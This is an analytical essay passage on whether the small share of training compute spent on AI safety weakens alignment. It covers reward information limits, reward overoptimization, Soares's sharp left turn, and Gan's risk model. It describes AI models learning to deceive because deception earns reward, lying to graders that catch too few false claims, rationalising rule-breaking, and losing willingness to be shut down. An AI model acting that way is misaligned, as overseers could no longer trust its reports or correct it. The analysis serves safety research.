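The cost would not be prohibitive at the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took 41,000 GPU-hours, excluding R1-Zero and data creation. A developer could count all of those hours as capability training, repeat them in four runs, and add enough safety training to make up 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% of each run's total. The safety training would take 0, about 400, about 4,600 and 41,000 hours. Together the four runs would take about 210,000 hours, or roughly $420,000 at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour. Repeating each run to measure chance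 variation would multiply the cost, and the results might not hold for a much larger model.

Outsiders may soon see more of what happens during a frontier training run. On 16 November 2026 Apollo Research announced *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. One of the pilot's questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. The team could measure a model at many points in one run, but OpenAI would have to train the model again to learn the effect of changing the share of post-training compute that goes to safety.

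## Whether unequal compute implies unequal generalization

The argument from unequal compute depends on its second premise, that a model learns a trait more robustly when its developer uses more compute to train it. No published experiment tests this directly, so many of the arguments for and against it are theoretical. A developer can use extra compute to give more feedback, run longer episodes or optimise harder for the reward, and these don't all affect a trait in the same way.

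### How much a reward can teach

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares training methods by how much information they give a model. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reward that shows only whether the model passed or failed a task carries at most one bit, however long the attempt took.

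Pretraining provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but text becomes fairly predictable once a model has been trained on a lot of it, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning episode of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent episode of a million tokens provides at most a hundredth of that. Ord concludes that for long agent tasks, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

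In the running example, the model completes 800,000 short safety episodes and 800,000 long coding episodes. With pass-or-fail rewards, each episode provides at most one bit of information, so each set provides at most 800,000 bits. Safety therefore uses 1% of the compute but provides half of the maximum reward information. The model gets at most one bit per 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP of safety training and one per 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of coding training. Coding uses 99% of the compute because its episodes are longer, but by this measure the model may learn no more from them than from the safety episodes.

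Even at one bit per token, the 50 million tokens in the supervised fine-tuning version of the example would provide more than 60 times the maximum number of bits from the safety episodes, with less than a tenth of the compute. This may help explain why a few million tokens of careful advice changed Claude's behaviour so much in Anthropic's experiments.

These figures are upper limits on the information in the reward alone, and Ord warns that a model may learn much less than that. A single bit after 50,000 tokens of coding doesn't show which step went wrong, so it may be harder to learn from than a bit about a short answer. However, training also adjusts how the model responds to every error message and test result in a coding episode, so the episode can shape its habits in more detail than one bit suggests.

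A reward with more than two levels can carry more than one bit of information. In theory a 32-bit score could carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. If the safety grades in the running example took ten equally likely values and the coding rewards stayed pass-or-fail, each safety episode could carry up to 3.3 bits, and safety would account for 77% of the maximum reward information.

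The success rate matters even more. If a model passes with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail reward is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals one bit when p is 50% and falls towards zero as success becomes almost certain or almost impossible. In the table, coding has a fixed 50% success rate, while the rate for safety varies.

| Success rate on safety prompts | Bits per safety episode | Safety's share of maximum reward information |
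|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

A model that already handles 99.9% of its safety prompts well gets about 1% of its reward information from them, which happens to match their share of compute. If a model makes eight attempts at each prompt and succeeds 99% of the time, all eight attempts succeed on 92% of prompts, and under DeepSeek's method the model learns nothing from those prompts. Adding more of the same prompts would raise safety's share of compute, but the model wouldn't learn much from them, so to get more information the developer has to find prompts that the model still gets wrong.

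### Pushing harder on an imperfect reward

More feedback helps only if it rewards the right thing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a developer pushes a model hard towards a reward that only approximates what people want. Measuring this directly would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

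The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed a curve:

gain = d × (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it learned from. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the peak comes at a distance of 4.5. For any positive α and β, going twice as far as the peak loses 39% of the gain, and going 2.7 times as far loses all of it. Beyond that point the model is worse than before the training.

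That experiment is four years old, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same curve described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

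Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more preference data would help. Both their theory and their experiments suggest that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Letting the model move further than about log M risks over-optimization, while stopping much earlier leaves some of the possible gain unused.

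Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in M explained 57%. If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%, and doubling the largest dataset would add less than 3%. But the main experiments picked the best of many sampled answers and did not train the language model. Aouad and colleagues say the law still needs testing with human preferences and actual training.

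A developer that doubles its compute for preference-based safety training might therefore gain very little. Training twice as long against the same reward could make the model worse, as DeepSeek feared with R1. Collecting more comparisons would be less risky but might help only a little.

Some of the imbalance may exist because extra compute stops helping alignment sooner than it stops helping capability. Capability RL can run for longer because its automatic checks are harder to fool. If so, the second premise is wrong about how much alignment compute achieves, but the imbalance is still a concern because the developer would have no easy way to make its models' behaviour more robust while capability kept improving.

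These results may not apply to all safety training. A judge that reasons from a written policy might be harder to exploit than a model trained on preference pairs, and the peak might come much later.

### How long capability runs could weaken alignment

The length of a capability run can matter even if its reward carries little information, because training strengthens whatever earns reward, including traits that nobody intended. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an undated post written at Goodfire AI, gives the example of a model with human-like empathy that spends some of its reasoning wondering whether it should be doing mathematics and coding tasks all this time. A model with some stranger motive that never distracts it from millions of calculus problems would do slightly better, so training would favour that motive.

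A small advantage of this kind can compound. If each training step multiplied the odds of a bad habit by 1.001, the odds would grow 2.7 times in 1,000 steps and about 22,000 times in 10,000 steps, roughly the length of the R1-Zero run. A developer that tested the model after 1,000 steps could easily miss the problem. But compute alone doesn't decide the outcome. By the same arithmetic, a penalty that more than cancelled the advantage at each step would make the habit fade, and it could take very little compute, as it did in Shen's experiment with resource limits.

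*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a more serious version of the danger. It argues that an advanced system trained like today's models could learn to deceive people because deception earns more reward, and could form goals that still guide it outside the situations it was trained in. More capability RL would give such goals more time to develop and make the system better at pursuing them.

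Capability training may also weaken what a model learned earlier, because nothing in it protects that learning unless the reward covers good conduct or the developer penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Gnani.AI's model lost much of its habit of answering in Indian languages this way. *Selective Generalization*, a study of how to train capabilities without harming alignment, found a consistent trade-off between the two, and mixing in alignment data was not enough to prevent the harm. It also reports that, according to Claude 4's model card, training on AI safety data had made alignment worse. A developer that counted such data towards its safety share would have raised that share while making the model less aligned.

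Capability training does not always have this effect. When OpenAI trained models on mathematics, coding and reasoning, most of the models' alignment scores in chat improved.

The last part of the case is that capability RL covers situations that safety training doesn't. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that alignment training is likely to fail in situations far from its training examples, so developers should train on a broader set. A 500-token safety answer gives a model no practice at acting 40,000 tokens into a task, when it may have found a password, failed a test six times and nearly run out of time. Capability RL puts the model in such situations and rewards it for finishing the task.

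Generalization is the best reason to care about compute rather than information. Short safety prompts provide information with little compute, but that information is about short conversations. To teach restraint late in a long task, a developer may have to run the whole task, which takes as much compute as a coding episode. Claude 4 misbehaved in agent tests after alignment training mostly on ordinary chat, which is consistent with this explanation. But making the chat prompts more varied also helped, so training episodes may not need to be as long as the real task.

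### How a small safety share could be enough

Good conduct may be easier to teach than advanced mathematics because the model has already learned most of what it needs. A pretrained model has read many descriptions of honest people and can write convincingly as one. If alignment training only has to select one of 1,000 characters the model can already play, it needs about 10 bits of information in principle, and the running example's safety episodes provide up to 80,000 times that.

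That calculation assumes that the right character earns different feedback from the wrong ones. An honest character and one that is honest only when someone might check would earn the same reward in a test where both expect a check, so no amount of feedback from such tests would separate them. A model familiar with good conduct doesn't necessarily behave well either, as OpenAI found with its documents about well-behaved AIs. The cheese experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the text a model is trained on before alignment training can help or hurt.

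A second reply is that capability helps alignment. A model trained to respect people's privacy that also reasons well can work out what privacy requires in an unfamiliar computer system, so its developer doesn't have to provide an example for every case. Reasoning training would then help a small amount of alignment training generalize to more situations, and using more compute for capability could improve behaviour.

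This works only if the model already has the right motive. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* compares two flaws that a model might pick up in training. One is a false belief that problems with logarithms usually have answers starting with 2. When the model uses such an answer in a bridge simulation, the simulation fails, and the model can trace and correct the mistake. The other is a desire to make people depend on it, mixed with a desire to be nice. The model may notice this desire too, but there is no failed simulation to show that the desire is wrong, so whether the model changes it depends on what else the model already wants.

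Better reasoning may make a model with flawed motives more dangerous, since it helps the model find excuses for breaking its rules. The Qwen models that had learned only a list of rules found such excuses. A model that reasons better can therefore probably apply its rules, but its reasoning ability is poor evidence that it will do so.

Another reply questions the division between capability and alignment training. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* predicts that developers will train agents to follow instructions on many kinds of easily graded tasks. If those instructions include limits, and the reward depends on keeping to them, each coding episode would also give the model practice in good conduct, including deep into long tasks, which short safety prompts don't cover. Safety's share of compute would then look tiny only because the developer had labelled these episodes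 as capability training.

This reply is weak because it relies on tasks that are easy to grade, and honesty is often hard to grade. Suppose a model has failed a coding task. An honest report earns a reward of 0.2, while a false claim of success earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. If the grader catches 90% of false claims, lying earns 0.1 on average, so training reinforces honesty. If it catches only 70%, lying earns 0.3 and training reinforces lying. Extra compute would then make the model more dishonest, though the developer would count all of it as alignment training. Whether such tasks help depends far more on the grader's quality than on the number of episodes.

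### Why equal spending would not refute Soares

The original case for the gap thesis does not depend on the second premise. Soares compares good reasoning to an "attractor well" that many kinds of training lead into, but he sees no such well for the goals developers intend.

Soares illustrates this with OpenMind, a fictional company that takes alignment training seriously. It trains its system to accept shutdown, to avoid stripping the landscape in a video game and to answer moral questions correctly, and the training works. When the system later becomes much more capable, its skill at avoiding errors carries over but its willingness to be shut down does not. Soares doesn't mention how much compute OpenMind used for alignment and how much for capabilities, and the story would be the same if the amounts were equal.

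Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022). In the Goodfire post's fuller version, a poorly designed environment can still make a model smarter, because the model has to cope with whatever it finds there. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would still learn something useful. But a poorly designed alignment reward teaches the wrong values, and nothing outside the developer's supervision corrects them.

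If the developer in the running example gave half of its compute to safety, the extra training would still use whatever rewards and examples the developer could make. Soares would expect the resulting alignment to be shallow. His argument is hard to test because both good and bad test results would be consistent with it. He admits that most of the early evidence he expects is already available, and calls this inconvenient. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that reached certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, although he can't say in advance which levels.

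Less extreme failures can still help distinguish the two explanations. If compute is the cause, more of the same alignment training should improve behaviour in new situations. If feedback is the cause, better training should improve it even when the amount stays the same. So far, improving the training has usually had the larger effect, most clearly when Anthropic added ethical reasons to its training scenarios. This favours the feedback explanation for today's models, but it doesn't establish Soares's prediction that better feedback would fail after a large jump in capability.

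Developers also provide feedback by finding failures and correcting them in the next model. One participant in the debate around *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* expects capability to grow smoothly enough for this to continue, with each generation revealing what the training data lack. Another objected that this amounts to predicting there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. The review tries to reconcile the two sides partly by considering how much autonomy the AI has. People can correct a system they closely supervise, but may not correct one that learns and acts largely alone. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

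### What Gan's model assumes about safety compute

The benefit of extra safety compute depends on its rate of return, which nobody has measured well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows how much a model's results can depend on the rate it assumes. The paper models safety research, which produces knowledge, rather than the safety share of a training run, but the same question about returns applies to both.

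In Gan's baseline, an AI company takes 18 months to go from automating coding to building AI that outperforms top human experts. It gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies the danger at every later moment by e^(−S). The speed at which knowledge grows depends on safety's share of compute, s:

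speed relative to baseline = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%).

Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 14.5% speeds it up by 35%. The 35% would be 190% if learning were proportional to compute, and 7% if nine tenths of the baseline learning needed no dedicated compute.

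Gan also varies the productivity of safety research, meaning how much knowledge a month of work adds. The table shows the probability of a catastrophic loss of human control when the extra safety compute comes from customers.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half of baseline | 93.5% | 88.4% |
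| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 51.1% | 30.7% |

Nearly tripling safety's share of compute cuts the risk by 17 percentage points when research has baseline productivity, but by only about 1 point when it is a quarter as productive. A company that gives 5% of its compute to safety and has highly productive research also has a lower risk than one that gives 14.5% and has baseline productivity. Safety's share alone is therefore weak evidence of how safe a company is.

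Gan took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce it to 40%. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a similar increase in safety's share lowers it to about 16%. These risk levels are not forecasts.

The assumed returns to safety compute also affect where the extra compute should come from, and when those returns are weak, the best policy depends on why. Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow. If nine tenths of safety learning needs only time, Gan finds that the company should slow capability research, because extra safety compute adds little. But if all safety learning is only a tenth as productive as in the baseline, extra time is worth little too, and the company should take the compute from customers.

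In the extreme case where safety research yields no new knowledge, moving compute from capability to safety makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level of capability without any new protection. This applies to a steady cut in capability research. An early pause can still help, as Gan found in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), because compute accumulates during the pause and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster.

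Nobody has fitted a curve like Gan's to alignment training, but Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 gives a rough idea of the two effects. Nearly tripling the data, which resembles a higher safety share in Gan's terms, cut misbehaviour about threefold. Adding ethical reasons, which resembles higher productivity, cut it about fivefold.
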